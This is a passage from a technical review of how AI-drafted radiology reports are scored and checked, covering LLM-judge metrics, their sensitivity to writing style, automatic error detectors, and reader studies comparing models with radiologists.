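The last two types concern comparisons, but neither specifically covers a change that is described incorrectly. If the reference calls an effusion larger and the draft calls it smaller, a reader could count a type 5 error, a type 6 error, or both.

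The candidates were real reports on other patients, not AI-written ones, and were chosen because they scored highest against the reference on one of four automatic scores. ReXVal therefore shows how well a score ranks fairly similar human reports, and the results may not hold for the mistakes models typically make. The radiologists also counted errors without explaining their counts, and *ReEvalMed* (2025) found that they often disagreed. For one of the four sets of candidates, the average correlations between their counts ranged from about zero to 0.44.

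Some later reviews by radiologists give comparisons little weight or none. In *Patient-specific multimodal learning with multi-view contrastive alignment for chest X-ray report generation*, two radiologists checked reports on 50 cases for only the first four types of error, so a stale comparison could not count as an error. In *ReFiSco*, a dataset of line-by-line corrections, any generated comparison with a prior study counts as an error that needs no action. *ReXErr-v1*, a dataset of deliberately inserted errors, offers a possible reason for this leniency: references to missing scans are easier to detect than false or omitted findings. But they are easier to detect only if the reader knows that the patient has no earlier scan or that the model didn't receive one.

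### When the reference contains a comparison

Counting errors of types 5 and 6 can reward an image-only model for guessing at a change, as an invented example shows. The radiologist had yesterday's X-ray and wrote "Small left pleural effusion, larger than yesterday. No pneumothorax." The model has only today's image. The last column uses the GREEN formula, which divides the number of matched findings by the number of matched findings plus significant errors. The column assumes both comparison errors are significant.

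| Draft | Errors | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Small left pleural effusion. No pneumothorax. | One omitted comparison | 2/3 = 0.67 |
| Small left pleural effusion, larger than before. No pneumothorax. | None | 2/2 = 1.00 |
| Small left pleural effusion, smaller than before. No pneumothorax. | One omitted comparison and one not in the reference | 2/4 = 0.50 |

The first draft is the only one the model could justify, and it scores lower than the lucky guess.

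Guessing can also lower the average error count. Compared with saying nothing about change, a guess removes one error if the reference contains the same comparison and adds one if it doesn't. A model would therefore make the fewest errors on average by writing "larger" whenever more than half of the references for similar images do.

Banerjee and colleagues' results show a small effect of this kind. They scored each model against the original reports and against copies from which GPT-4 had removed most comparisons. For the model before preference training, RadGraph-F1 fell from 0.2005 on the original reports to 0.1924 on the edited ones. For the model trained with standard DPO, which rarely made comparisons, it barely changed (0.1937 to 0.1932). The model without preference training scored higher on the original reports and slightly lower on the edited ones, though neither difference was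 statistically significant. By RadCliQ, the DPO model was better on both sets, but significantly so only on the edited one. The true effect is probably larger, because 36% of the lines with comparisons still had one after editing, according to the team's word list.

### Language models as judges

Newer scores use a language model to list the differences between the two reports. GREEN does this with the six ReXVal error types. It gives credit for normal findings that match, so it can detect a missing negative if the reference includes it.

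Baharoon, Heintz and colleagues (2026), in *CRIMSON*, deliberately leave normal findings out, because radiologists differ in how many they write. Their judge, GPT-5.2, extracts only the abnormal findings and gives each a weight: 1 if urgent, 0.5 if it would change the patient's care less urgently, 0.25 if it is minor, and 0 if it is expected for the patient's age. A draft loses points for false findings, missing ones, and errors in eight attributes, one of which is change over time. A matched finding of weight $w$ earns

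$$w\times\frac{w}{w+e}$$

where $e$ is 0.5 for each significant attribute error. The program adds up these credits, subtracts the weights of any false findings, and divides by the total weight of the findings in the reference.

Suppose the reference lists a growing effusion and a nodule, each weighted 0.5, and the draft calls the effusion "smaller" and omits the nodule. If the judge considers the wrong change significant, the effusion earns half its weight, so the score is 0.25 out of 1 instead of 0.5. CRIMSON can therefore penalise an invented change in an effusion, but probably not a stale "heart size is unchanged" when the heart is normal, because there is no abnormal finding to attach the error to.

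Baharoon and colleagues also wrote 30 test cases, which a score passes if it ranks the drafts as three radiologists did. CRIMSON passed all 30, GREEN 10, CheXbert and RadCliQ eight each, and RadGraph five. The test favours CRIMSON, however, because one of its ten categories checks that a score gives no credit for normal findings, a rule CRIMSON was designed to follow. CRIMSON and GREEN were much closer on ReXVal. The team measured agreement using Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two measures rank all drafts in the same order and 0 if the rankings are unrelated. CRIMSON's τ ranged from 0.61 to 0.71 across the four sets of candidates and GREEN's from 0.62 to 0.70, with each ahead on two sets.

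*RadMatch* criticises CRIMSON for ignoring negatives that answer the doctor's question. The RadMatch program extracts normal and abnormal findings from both reports, matches them, and grades each match on ten attributes, including change. It also rates each finding's importance. If a doctor orders a CT scan to look for a blood clot in the lungs, leaving out "no pulmonary embolism" is a critical error. Leaving out or adding a routine normal finding doesn't count as an error.

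This comes closest to how a clinician would treat a missing negative, but the program still can't penalise an omission that the radiologist also made. It can also miss unfounded comparisons. When two statements both call a structure normal, the only difference it recognises is in how certain they are, so adding "unchanged" to a normal heart isn't penalised. Extra detail on an abnormal finding counts as an error only if it adds a clinical claim, and the judge has to decide whether an unfounded "stable" adds one.

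Both CRIMSON and RadMatch use a normal report as a baseline. A draft scores 0 on CRIMSON if it is no better than a normal template (or 1 if the reference is normal too). *RadMatch* tested this baseline by submitting the same normal report for every patient in a collection. On MIMIC-CXR, that fixed text averaged 2.53 significant errors per patient, compared with 2.08 for the best of ten models. Only three of the ten did significantly better than the fixed text. Nearly all the CT models did worse than the fixed text because they added so many unsupported findings. One of them, Merlin, reported a hysterectomy in 84% of its drafts for one collection, and in 86% of the drafts for patients whose radiologist had described a prostate.

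### The same findings in a different style

In September 2026, Jeong and colleagues measured how much these scores depend on the radiologist's writing style. They grouped the differences between radiologists' reports into four dimensions:

| Dimension | What varies |
|---|---|
| Organization | Headings or continuous text; which details go in the findings and which in the impression |
| Completeness | Every normal finding, or mainly the important abnormalities |
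| Granularity | Each anatomical part or the whole organ; measurements or words such as "moderate" |
| Language | Choice of terms; how the report expresses doubt; "no pleural effusion" or "pleural spaces are clear" |

Their program, ReREF, uses the language model o3 to rewrite a reference report in one of 12 ways along these dimensions. A second call to o3 checks that the rewrite changes the style but not the clinical meaning, and sends failures back for up to five attempts. It also rejects rewrites that would need new information, such as a measurement the radiologist never gave.

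Thirteen radiologists then reviewed 480 pairs of original and rewritten reports, ten for each kind of rewrite in each of four collections. The rewritten report was at least as realistic as the original in 445 pairs (92.7%). The radiologists rated 89.4% of the pairs clinically equivalent and found a minor discrepancy in 9.4%. The other six pairs (1.2%) had a difference that could change the patient's care.

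The team gave nine models only the current exam and had them write findings for 13,533 studies from MIMIC-CXR, CheXpert Plus, IU X-ray and ReXGradient-160K. It scored the same drafts against the original and rewritten references. For each kind of rewrite, the team calculated the change in average score for each of the 36 combinations of model and collection, then divided it by the score's normal spread across the combinations. The table shows how widely the middle half of these changes varied, which would be zero if a rewrite raised every average by the same amount.

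| Score | Average over the 12 rewrites | Worst rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| CRIMSON | 0.08 | 0.35 |
| GREEN | 0.25 | 0.74 |
| RadCliQ | 0.51 | 1.10 |
| RadGraph-F1 | 0.74 | 1.54 |

These shifts are large enough to change which model looks best. On MIMIC-CXR, Libra ranked first by RadCliQ and CheXOne third. When the references condensed the normal findings, CheXOne rose to first and Libra fell to second, although none of the drafts had changed. Over all 12 rewrites, Libra scored significantly worse than CheXOne in six, about the same in four and significantly better in only two. (Libra is designed to compare two scans, and the team gave it the current image twice, so neither rank shows how well it works with a real prior study.)

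Much of the shift comes from small wording habits. On ReXGradient-160K, MedVersa used the word "cardiomediastinal" in 59.6% of its drafts, while MedGemma, which tends to describe the heart and mediastinum separately, used it in 0.7%. When the references also merged the two structures, MedVersa's average RadCliQ score improved by 0.07 and MedGemma's worsened by 0.13.

The effect on a single draft can be much bigger. One draft missed a granuloma, a small and usually harmless scar in the lung, but correctly described the pleura as normal. GREEN scored it 0.833 against the original reference, which is what the formula gives for five matched findings and one significant error. When the draft was compared with a shorter reference that summed up the normal pleural findings in more general terms, GREEN found no matches and scored it 0.

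### What this means for missing negatives

A low score on GREEN or RadGraph-F1 can mean that a draft lacks a negative the doctor needed, or only that the radiologist writes longer reports than the model. So if the score rises after training on reports with added negatives, as in SemEnrich, the drafts may only be closer in style to the test reports, and the rise doesn't show that the model has learned when a negative is useful.

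Style affects CRIMSON and CheXbert-F1 much less. Their rankings rarely changed significantly in Jeong and colleagues' tests, but largely because they ignore negatives. If a doctor has just placed a central line and the patient has no abnormality, CRIMSON can give a perfect score to a draft that doesn't mention a pneumothorax.

The radiologists' ratings don't show whether condensed reports are safe either. The instructions gave an example of two equivalent reports, one covering every normal finding and the other only the key abnormalities. Reviewers were to flag an omission only if it could make the treating doctor miss something that needed action. A high equivalence rate shows that o3 followed that definition, but it isn't evidence that doctors don't need the omitted negatives.

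Jeong and colleagues recommend reference reports that follow the style of the hospital that will use the model, or several equivalent references in different styles for general comparisons. To count missing negatives, the references also have to state the negatives that matter for each patient's indication, and someone has to decide which those are. RadMatch has rules for deciding which negatives matter, but it can only apply them to negatives that the reference contains.

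### Which errors the judges find

In *Towards Better Aligned LLM Judges for Radiology Report Evaluation*, Bologna, Wilkens and colleagues (2026) tested how well model judges count each type of error. They used the original GREEN prompt and their own version of it, VERT, which also asks the judge for an overall score. The expert counts covered three drafts for each of 148 chest X-rays and came from the dataset that Xu and Zhang (2025) released with their scoring toolkit, *RadEval*.

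For false and omitted findings, Kendall's τ between the judges' and the experts' counts was between 0.52 and 0.59. For the other four types, including both kinds of comparison error, it was between 0.26 and 0.47. Those errors are rarer, so the estimates are less certain, but a judge's count of stale comparisons is evidently less reliable than its count of invented diseases. Most judges also overcounted errors in drafts with fewer than six and undercounted them in drafts with more, which makes good and bad drafts look more alike than they are.

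The team then used GPT-4.1 to insert one, two or three errors into otherwise correct reports on many kinds of scan. An expert read 100 of the altered reports and found six implausible. The table shows the agreement between the number of errors inserted and the number that GPT-4.1 mini, as the judge, found.

| Method | False findings | Missing findings |
|---|---|---|
| GREEN | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| VERT | 0.89 | 0.75 |
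| VERT with ten worked examples | 0.87 | 0.74 |

The judges found most of the false findings but undercounted omissions when a report had more than one, which favours models that leave a lot out. Inserted errors are probably easier to find than real ones because the rest of the report is identical to the reference. The judges would therefore likely find a smaller share of the errors in ordinary drafts, particularly false findings.

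Bologna and colleagues also found that CRIMSON agreed less well with the experts than GREEN did, with a τ of 0.20 to 0.26 on the RadEval data compared with 0.29 to 0.33. So CRIMSON's good results on ReXVal don't carry over even to other chest X-ray reports. A plain count of the errors listed by GREEN's judge agreed with the experts much better than either score, at 0.51 to 0.56, because the experts had also counted errors rather than calculated a ratio.

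On a larger set of reports from the same dataset, RadMatch's count of significant errors had a τ of 0.52, more than twice that of the best earlier score in its comparison. Much of that lead may come from using a count. *RadMatch* itself reports that asking the same language model for the number of significant errors in a single call did about as well (0.56). The advantage of the longer procedure is that a radiologist can check each error. Three radiologists did this for 60 studies and confirmed 93.6% of the errors RadMatch had counted. They agreed less often with its ratings of importance: of 100 errors it had rated significant, they kept 75 at that level.

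### What each measure can detect

In the table below, "If reference differs" means that the measure can detect the error only where the radiologist's report differs from the draft on that point. For example, it misses a stale "unchanged" that matches the radiologist's report.

| Failure | Keyword counters | CheXbert-F1 | RadGraph-F1, RadCliQ | GREEN | CRIMSON | RadMatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
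| Stale comparison | Yes, if the wording is on the list | No | If reference differs | If reference differs | Sometimes, for abnormal findings | Sometimes, for abnormal findings |
| Wrong change, with a prior study supplied | No | No | Weakly | If reference differs | If reference differs, for abnormal findings | If reference differs, for abnormal findings |
| Invented abnormality | No | Only labelled diseases | If reference differs | If reference differs | If reference differs | If reference differs |
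| Abnormality omitted by the draft only | No | Only labelled diseases | Yes | Yes, but undercounts several | Yes, unless expected for age | Yes |
| Abnormality omitted by both draft and reference | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| Missing negative | No | No | If reference states it | If reference states it | No | If reference states it and it matters for the patient |

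## Automatic checks on a finished draft

A hospital can also check a finished draft against the patient's record, other drafts by the same model, or the image. It can't use scores such as GREEN and CRIMSON for this because they compare a draft with a radiologist's report, which hasn't been written yet.

### Checking comparisons against the record

The simplest check needs no AI. A program flags any sentence that contains comparison wording if the hospital's archive has no earlier scan of the patient. But the archive may hold a scan that the model didn't receive, and a program that checks the archive instead of the model's input would then miss an invented comparison.

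| Prior study | Comparison in the draft | Rule based on the record | Rule based on the model's input |
|---|---|---|---|
| None exists | Unfounded | Flags it | Flags it |
| On file, but the model didn't receive it | Unfounded, perhaps right by luck | Misses it | Flags it |
| The model received it | Correct | Lets it pass | Lets it pass |
| The model received it | Wrong | Misses it | Misses it |

The second row can be the most common case. Suppose 88.6% of patients have a prior study, as in the MIMIC-CXR test set, and a model given only the current image makes a comparison in 30% of its drafts (a figure invented for this example), whether or not the patient has a prior study. In 1,000 drafts, 300 would contain an unfounded comparison. A rule based on the patient's record could flag only the 34 for patients with no prior study, while a rule based on the model's input could flag all 300.

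The number of comparisons the check flags depends on how well the program recognises them. A word list misses some and raises false alarms. The hardest comparisons to recognise contain no obvious comparison word. *RadFlag* (Zhang, Sambara and colleagues, 2024) reproduces a draft that begins "The patient has been extubated" and later says that a feeding tube is gone. Nobody could know either from a single image, but neither statement contains any of the eight most common comparison words.

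A stricter rule could require the date of the comparison to match a scan on file, but this might raise false alarms. In *Improving Radiology Report Error Detection Using a Multipass Large Language Model*, the first version of the system compared details in the report's header, such as dates, too rigidly with the main text and flagged false contradictions. Removing the header solved the problem there, but a check on comparisons needs the dates, so it would have to compare them less rigidly.

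### When the record is incomplete

The Diagnostic Imaging column *paling comparison*, written by a radiologist, describes software at the radiology group vRad that finds the latest relevant scan, displays it beside the new one and fills in the reference to it. The columnist thinks scans at other facilities are probably the most common reason for a missing comparison. In another Diagnostic Imaging column, *alternatives to addenda sabotaging productivity in radiology*, a radiologist complains of often being told that a patient has no earlier scans and then receiving one a day or two later.

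Software can also miss scans that are on file. According to *Natural Language Processing and Graph Theory*, automatic selection favours scans of the same body region. If a new scan shows a mass at the top of the lung, the software may therefore miss an earlier CT of the neck or shoulder that also shows that area.

These gaps don't weaken a rule based on the model's input, because a model can't make a valid comparison with a scan it never received, even if another hospital has it. But the gaps mean the software may be right to write "no earlier scans are available" and wrong to write "the patient has had no earlier scans." A comparison line that software fills in automatically is also poor evidence that the model had the scan.

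Deleting "stable" from a flagged sentence about the heart would lose information, as it does in training reports. Highlighting the sentence or having the model describe the heart again from the image would be safer. Developers can also use the same record earlier, as Kang and colleagues did with separate prompts for patients with and without prior studies. Their prompt for patients without prior studies leaves out the request to compare but doesn't forbid comparisons, so a check afterwards would still be useful.

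A similar rule could catch missing negatives. *Evidence-Linked Radiology Reporting* proposes software that looks for empty required fields as well as unsupported claims, though it reports no test results. If the order lists a newly placed central line, the template could require a statement about pneumothorax. The rule can detect that the statement is missing, but it can't determine whether the patient has a pneumothorax. If the draft is sent back to the model to fill the gap, the model could just guess, as in the checklist study.

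### Drawing the same report ten times

In 2024, two groups tried to detect errors by looking for disagreements between several drafts for the same image. The idea is that a model's drafts will vary more where it is uncertain. The method needs no access to the model's internal state, so it also works with commercial models.

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Consistency-Based Uncertainty Quantification for Factuality in Radiology Report Generation*, generated one main draft $\hat r$ and ten further drafts $\tilde r_1,\ldots,\tilde r_{10}$ at random. They used GREEN to measure how well the main draft agreed with each of the others, and defined its uncertainty as

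$$U=\frac{1}{10}\sum_{t=1}^{10}\bigl(1-\text{GREEN}(\hat r,\tilde r_t)\bigr)$$

They then withheld the most uncertain 20% of the drafts that the model RaDialog wrote on MIMIC-CXR. The average GREEN score of the remaining drafts rose by a relative 10%, seemingly from about 0.29 to about 0.32. A radiologist would have to write the withheld fifth of the reports without a draft.

GREEN measured both the uncertainty and the improvement, which probably makes the method look better than it is. The correlation between uncertainty and quality was −0.53 when GREEN measured quality, −0.41 with RadCliQ and −0.28 with RadGraph. A simpler method based on shared wording did almost as well when RadCliQ measured quality (−0.37).

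The team also counted references to earlier scans, using the 43 word fragments from the preference-training study. As they withheld more of the uncertain drafts, both the share of drafts with a reference and the number of references per draft clearly fell. Withholding drafts at random had no such effect. But this doesn't prove that the method detects stale comparisons. Patients with complicated disease probably have less consistent drafts and also more comparisons, so withholding their drafts would lower the count even if the comparisons were perfectly consistent. A better test would match the withheld and remaining drafts for length and number of abnormalities.

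### Errors that every draft repeats

Resampling works poorly for an error that the model makes habitually. Suppose a program flags a sentence if fewer than six of ten further drafts support it, and each draft supports it independently with the same probability. The chance of a flag is then:

| Probability that a draft supports the sentence | Chance that the program flags it |
|---|---|
| 0.20 | 99% |
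| 0.48 | 67% |
| 0.75 | 8% |
| 0.90 | 0.2% |

If a model writes "unchanged" for nine out of ten images of a certain type, the program will almost never flag the word for those images. Developers usually make this worse by generating the main draft with settings that favour likely words, so the stale comparisons that appear in it tend to be the ones that the other drafts repeat.

RadFlag, a method by Zhang and colleagues, applies this threshold to the model MedVersa. GPT-4 counts how many of ten further drafts at least partially support each sentence. Under its instructions, a sentence that refers to an earlier scan has partial support even if the other draft lacks that reference. "Heart size is unchanged" could therefore pass even if all ten other drafts describe the heart as normal. The team also chose test reports with few references to earlier scans, so the results show little about stale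 comparisons.

RadFlag caught 28% of unsupported sentences of all kinds, and 73% of its flags were correct. Of 208 drafts, it flagged 57, which averaged 4.2 unsupported sentences each, and accepted 151, which averaged 1.9. It caught 54 of 141 unsupported sentences about devices but only 9 of 72 about the pleura, where effusions and pneumothorax occur. (The appendix appears to swap two column headings, so these counts follow the totals in the main text.) GPT-4 also judged which sentences were unsupported, by comparing them with the radiologist's report, and agreed with clinicians on 84% of a sample.

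Wang and colleagues had a similar problem with pneumothorax. Among patients who had one, uncertainty correlated with GREEN at only −0.08, compared with −0.68 among patients with no abnormal findings. The team suggests the model saw too few cases in training. Low uncertainty therefore can't be relied on as a sign that a report is right about pneumothorax, one of the most important findings.

They also scored single sentences. In 82.9% of drafts, the sentence with the highest uncertainty was also the least accurate when compared with the radiologist's report. This figure is probably too high. When RadGraph could not extract anything from a sentence, the team gave it both the highest uncertainty and the lowest accuracy, so the two agreed automatically. The sentence with the lowest uncertainty was the most accurate in only 59.1% of drafts, which the team attributes to errors the model makes with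 confidence.

Deleting uncertain sentences, 13% of the total, raised RadGraph precision from 0.215 to 0.229 but lowered recall from 0.180 to 0.172, because some of the deleted text was correct. Neither method checks for omissions. If all eleven drafts leave out a nodule or "no pneumothorax", comparing them won't reveal the omission.

### Comparing the draft with the image

Finding an abnormality omitted from the whole report requires evidence from outside the text. *Large Language Model–Assisted Radiology Report Quality Assurance* evaluates a text-only checker and defines an omission only as a mismatch between the findings and the impression, so it doesn't cover abnormalities missing from both.

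Cheng, Wen and Lu (2026), in *Multimodal Error Detection in Chest X-ray Reports*, add the image in two steps. An existing classifier gives the X-ray a score between 0 and 1 for each of nine findings. A small language model, RAD-LINTER, then reads the report beside these scores and flags disagreements according to fixed thresholds:

| How the report describes the finding | Score of 0.6 or more | Score of 0.2 or less |
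|---|---|---|
| Present | No flag | Contradiction |
| Uncertain | Hedging | No flag |
| Explicitly absent | Omission | No flag |
| Not mentioned | Omission | No flag |

Scores between the thresholds never cause a flag. A missing negative belongs in the bottom right cell, so the checker doesn't flag it either. The checker also has no category for comparisons, so "stable pleural effusion" passes whenever the effusion score is high, even if the patient has never had a scan before. It can still catch some of the harm that stale comparisons do. The keyword rules that produced the labels don't treat "heart size is stable" as a mention of an enlarged heart, so the phrase counts as an omission if the score for an enlarged heart is high.

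### What the 98.5% measures

To test the checker, Cheng and colleagues took pairs of real reports, one describing a finding as present and the other not. They combined each report once with a high score and once with a low score, both from other patients' X-rays. Two of the four combinations are consistent and two aren't, so a checker that uses only the report, or only the scores, gets exactly half right.

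| Checker | Correct judgements |
|---|---|
| RAD-LINTER, report and image scores | 98.5% |
| Keyword rules, report and image scores | 80.5% |
| The same language model before this training, report and image scores | 52.7% |
| Trained language model, report only | 50.0% |

The 50% follows from the design of the test, so the gap doesn't show how much image evidence would help in a hospital. In an earlier version of the experiment, the team inserted errors into reports, and a model that received only the text achieved an F1 score of 90.5 out of 100, evidently because the edits had left traces in the wording. Tests with inserted errors can therefore make a checker appear to use the image when it doesn't.

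The 98.5% accuracy measures how well RAD-LINTER applies the thresholds, not how often its flags are medically correct. Radiologists, not AI, wrote the reports, and no clinician checked the labels. Three quarters of the test groups concerned an enlarged heart or atelectasis, and none concerned pneumothorax. On a second set, which included reports that two automatic labellers had interpreted differently, RAD-LINTER was 93.4% accurate, compared with 75.3% for the keyword rules.

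The classifier's mistakes would cause false flags. If each of the nine findings had an independent 2% chance of a misleading score (a hypothetical figure), $1-0.98^9$, or 17%, of correct reports would get at least one false flag. The classifier may also miss the same findings as the model that wrote the draft, because most of the collections it trained on took their labels from radiologists' reports. Where those reports omitted subtle findings, both models could have learned to miss them.

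*RadRef* (2026) uses the image to score false findings and omissions without a reference report. Two radiologists counted errors in 100 AI drafts and in the radiologist-written reports on the same X-rays. With standard settings, the score agreed with them about which report was better in 63.0% of cases, compared with 50% expected by chance. Another configuration reached 68.5%. That may be enough to compare models over many cases, but a hospital couldn't rely on it to approve individual drafts.

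### Reviewing proposed corrections

A checker can also suggest a correction, which then has to be checked against the image. Sun, Jagtiani and colleagues (2026), in *RADAR*, tested this step on abdominal CT scans from an emergency department. They took senior radiologists' revisions to trainees' preliminary reports and turned them into short proposed edits. They then asked three general-purpose models from Google and Alibaba whether the scan supported each edit, how serious the discrepancy was, and what type of edit it was.

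The 30 test scans had 153 real edits, of which 110 added something missing from the preliminary report. A radiologist fully agreed with 132 of the edits, so the team added 121 plausible but wrong ones to balance the test. On the combined set, the models correctly judged whether to accept an edit 46% to 69% of the time, depending on the model and how many slices it received. They got all three answers right for only 17% to 34% of edits.

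Gemini 3 Pro, with 20 slices per scan, judged 66% of the real edits correctly, and the totals imply that it rejected about 74% of the wrong ones. It could block many bad corrections, but it would also block many good ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro, given each scan as a video, judged 80% of the real edits correctly but rejected only about 20% of the wrong ones. A program that accepted every edit would be right on 86% of the real ones, better than any of the models.

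Newer models may do better, but the benchmark doesn't test whether they recognise false comparisons, because the team excluded all edits that referred to earlier scans.

### Weighing evidence during writing: RG-MVR

RG-MVR, the model that Fan and colleagues tested in Dalian, weighs evidence while it writes. It retrieves reports on other patients from the MIMIC-CXR training set, not the patient's own earlier reports. A learned gate then mixes the retrieved evidence $r$ with the image features $v$:

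$$e=g\odot r+(1-g)\odot v$$

Each entry of $g$ lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much of the corresponding feature comes from the reports ($\odot$ means multiplying entry by entry). The gate is meant to reduce the influence of a retrieved report that doesn't fit the image. Another part of the model predicts whether the draft should describe each disease as present, absent or uncertain, or not mention it. This could in principle help with missing negatives, but the automatic scores for the Dalian patients treated "absent" and "not mentioned" as the same.

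Two physicians reviewed drafts for the same 22 examinations from the baseline model and from RG-MVR:

| Unsupported content | Baseline drafts | RG-MVR drafts |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison with an earlier scan | 20 | 9 |
| Statement about a device or procedure | 15 | 7 |
| Any incorrect or unsupported statement | 22 | 20 |

The first two reductions are large, but the third could easily be chance. One reason is that a single bad sentence is enough to count a draft in the last row. If a draft has seven sentences and each is unsupported with a probability of 30%, 92% of drafts contain at least one such sentence. Halving the probability still leaves 68%. (These are invented figures, and they assume that the errors are independent.)

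The model was also poor at recognising disease in these patients. Its F1 score for disease labels was 0.483 on MIMIC-CXR but 0.071 in Dalian. When the team supplied the correct disease labels from the radiologists' reports, the score rose to 0.462, and the rate of unsupported disease labels fell from 88% to 26%. Removing retrieval made no significant difference to the main clinical scores, which suggests that better retrieval would not have fixed most of the errors.

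Retrieval may not explain the drop in comparisons either, since RG-MVR also differs from the baseline in other ways. On MIMIC-CXR, adding retrieval alone raised the rate of unsupported findings from 41.5% to 46.0%, and only the full combination lowered it, to 39.1%. The model had received no earlier scans, so a much simpler check, a rule based on the model's input, could have flagged the comparisons in the nine remaining drafts if it recognised their wording.

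## What radiologists find in drafts and what happens when they edit them

Some researchers have asked radiologists to judge drafts against the images, and others have given them drafts to edit during ordinary work. The two kinds of study can give different answers because a radiologist who edits carefully can fix a poor draft, and one in a hurry may sign a good draft without noticing its few errors.

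### Six reports on the same X-ray

Lim and colleagues compared five models in *European Radiology* in June 2026, using chest X-rays from 478 adults who came to a Seoul emergency department with fever or respiratory symptoms and had a chest CT the same day. Three chest radiologists looked at each X-ray and rated six reports on it, one from each model and the hospital's original, without knowing who or what had written them.

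The main rating scale was RADPEER, which the American College of Radiology developed so that radiologists could check each other's work. A score of 1 means the reviewer agrees with the report, 2 means an understandable miss, and 3 means an unacceptable one. The letter "b" marks a miss that is likely to matter for the patient. In the table below, a serious miss is a 3b, and an important miss is a 2b or a 3b. The team called hallucinations "unsupported information" and defined them as anything that a single frontal X-ray can't provide, such as a comparison or a measurement.

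| Source of the report | Serious miss | Important miss | Usable without edits | Unsupported information | Median length in words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists | 13.9% | 30.3% | 43.5% | 0.1% | 5 |
| AIRead | 5.3% | 20.3% | 58.2% | 0.3% | 10 |
| MedGemma | 16.8% | 27.9% | 42.9% | 5.4% | 275 |
| MAIRA-2 | 24.5% | 36.8% | 37.3% | 17.4% | 19 |
| MedVersa | 25.9% | 38.4% | 39.7% | 12.3% | 46 |
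| Lingshu | 43.0% | 57.1% | 25.3% | 11.0% | 32 |

The percentages are shares of ratings, with three ratings per report. AIRead, from the Korean company Soombit.ai, had fewer serious misses than the hospital's own reports, and the other four models had more. The raters would still have changed about four in ten of AIRead's drafts before signing them, and more than half of the radiologists' reports.

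The radiologists' reports had a median length of five words, which leaves little room for negatives such as "no pneumothorax". The raters still found 74.3% of them acceptable as written or with minor revision. Short reports are normal in Korea, and none of the rating criteria specifically covered missing negatives, so the study shows little about how often the drafts left out a negative that the doctor needed.

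### Comparisons, histories and phone calls

The radiologists' rate of 0.1% for unsupported information is low partly because of which reports Lim and colleagues excluded. They left out 19 patients whose original reports compared the X-ray with an earlier one and two whose reports relied heavily on clinical information. For this rate, they also left out three whose reports contained measurements. The exclusions are reasonable, since those radiologists may well have had the information they mentioned, but they mean that the 0.1% doesn't measure how often radiologists make unfounded comparisons.

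The exclusions also suggest why the models differed so much. Of 500 patients with the right symptoms, only 19 (3.8%) had original reports that made a comparison, whereas the share in MIMIC-CXR is between 40% and 76%. MIMIC-CXR was the main source of chest X-ray reports for MedVersa and MedGemma, and part of the training data for MAIRA-2. AIRead was trained on about 14 million X-rays with reports from 11 Korean hospitals and some American ones. If the Korean reports seldom make comparisons, AIRead would learn from next-word training to make few of them. Its developers may also have removed comparisons from the reports, or the larger training set may have helped.

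MAIRA-2 had the highest rate, although its designers built it to use a prior study, a side view and the indication. According to the supplement, Lim and colleagues left those inputs blank for every model that accepts them. MAIRA-2 may not have learned to treat a blank prior study as a signal not to compare, because about three quarters of its training samples had no prior study attached and the radiologists who wrote some of those reports had probably looked at one. The test fairly measures what MAIRA-2 does with a single image, but not what it does with the inputs it was designed for.

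MAIRA-2's rate was also higher in patients aged 65 and over (21.0%) than in younger ones (13.0%). This fits the idea that models write stale comparisons mostly for images that resemble those of frequently scanned patients, though the figures include other kinds of unsupported information. Lingshu's rate was higher for women (17.1%) than for men (6.9%), with no obvious reason.

MedGemma's 5.4% seems low for a model trained on MIMIC-CXR, but the prompt may explain it. The team asked Lingshu for findings and an impression but told MedGemma only to "Describe this X-ray", and it produced long descriptions that don't resemble the Boston reports.

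Some unsupported statements could be more dangerous than a stale "unchanged". A 26-year-old man with chest pain had a large pneumothorax on the right. MedVersa described it correctly but added a statement about communication with a physician, which no model could know had taken place. Radiologists often phone the treating doctor about a finding like this and record the call in the report. If such a sentence survives editing, a colleague may assume that someone has already made the call. (Lingshu didn't mention the pneumothorax at all.)

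In this study, Lim and colleagues don't count an invented abnormality as unsupported information, because an X-ray could in principle show it. Their preprint describes a 66-year-old woman with fever for whom Lingshu reported a breathing tube she didn't have. They classed this error as a false positive. AIRead's 0.3% therefore doesn't include invented abnormalities.

### Was AIRead better than radiologists?

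In the study, AIRead's drafts had well under half as many serious misses as the original reports. Trainees had written three quarters of the originals, but the gap was just as large for those written by specialists. The specialists' reports had a serious miss in 15.8% of ratings, compared with 4.4% for AIRead's drafts on the same patients.

Lim and colleagues suggest that a national strike by trainee doctors may have hurt the radiologists' performance, because the specialists had to cover the emergency department on top of their usual work. The strike can't be the main explanation, because the trainees wrote their reports before it began, and those reports had a serious miss in 13.3% of ratings.

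Rating all six reports on a patient in one session probably made the original reports look worse. If one draft mentioned a faint opacity, a rater would find it and mark down every report that had left it out. This would lower the ratings of five-word reports the most. Some radiologists may also have seen a minor finding and chosen not to mention it. But some may have seen the CT scan before they finalised the report, which would have made their reports look better.

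The raters also disagreed about which reports had a serious miss. Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.21 for the radiologists' reports and only 0.07 for AIRead's. If a share $p$ of ratings find a serious miss and the kappa is $\kappa$, the probability that a second rater confirms a serious miss found by the first is

$$p+\kappa(1-p)$$

This gives 12% for AIRead, 32% for the radiologists and 70% for Lingshu. Most of AIRead's serious misses were therefore rated serious by only one rater, while all three usually agreed that Lingshu's were serious. AIRead's lead still holds because the same three people rated every report, but the exact rates depend heavily on who the raters were.

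The study's two senior authors own shares in Soombit.ai, which makes AIRead, and one is its chief technical officer and the other its medical director. They helped conceive and supervise the work but, according to the disclosure in the preprint by Lim and colleagues, had no role in managing or analysing the data. The first author, who has no connection with the company, did that and was also one of the raters. Blinding and this division of labour give some protection against bias in the ratings, but they don't remove the advantage AIRead got from the design, which used Korean patients, raters accustomed to short Korean reports, and the single frontal image that AIRead was built for.

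### The same reports against CT

Lim and colleagues used a program to extract the findings from each report and compared them with what a radiologist saw on that day's CT. This check doesn't depend on the raters' opinion of the wording.

| Source of the report | Effusions reported (of 202) | False effusions (of 276 patients without one) | Nodules or masses reported (of 112) | False nodules or masses (of 366 patients without one) | Pneumothoraces reported (of 9) |
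|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists | 87 | 7 | 23 | 11 | 7 |
| AIRead | 138 | 22 | 41 | 46 | 7 |
| MedGemma | 145 | 69 | 30 | 63 | 2 |
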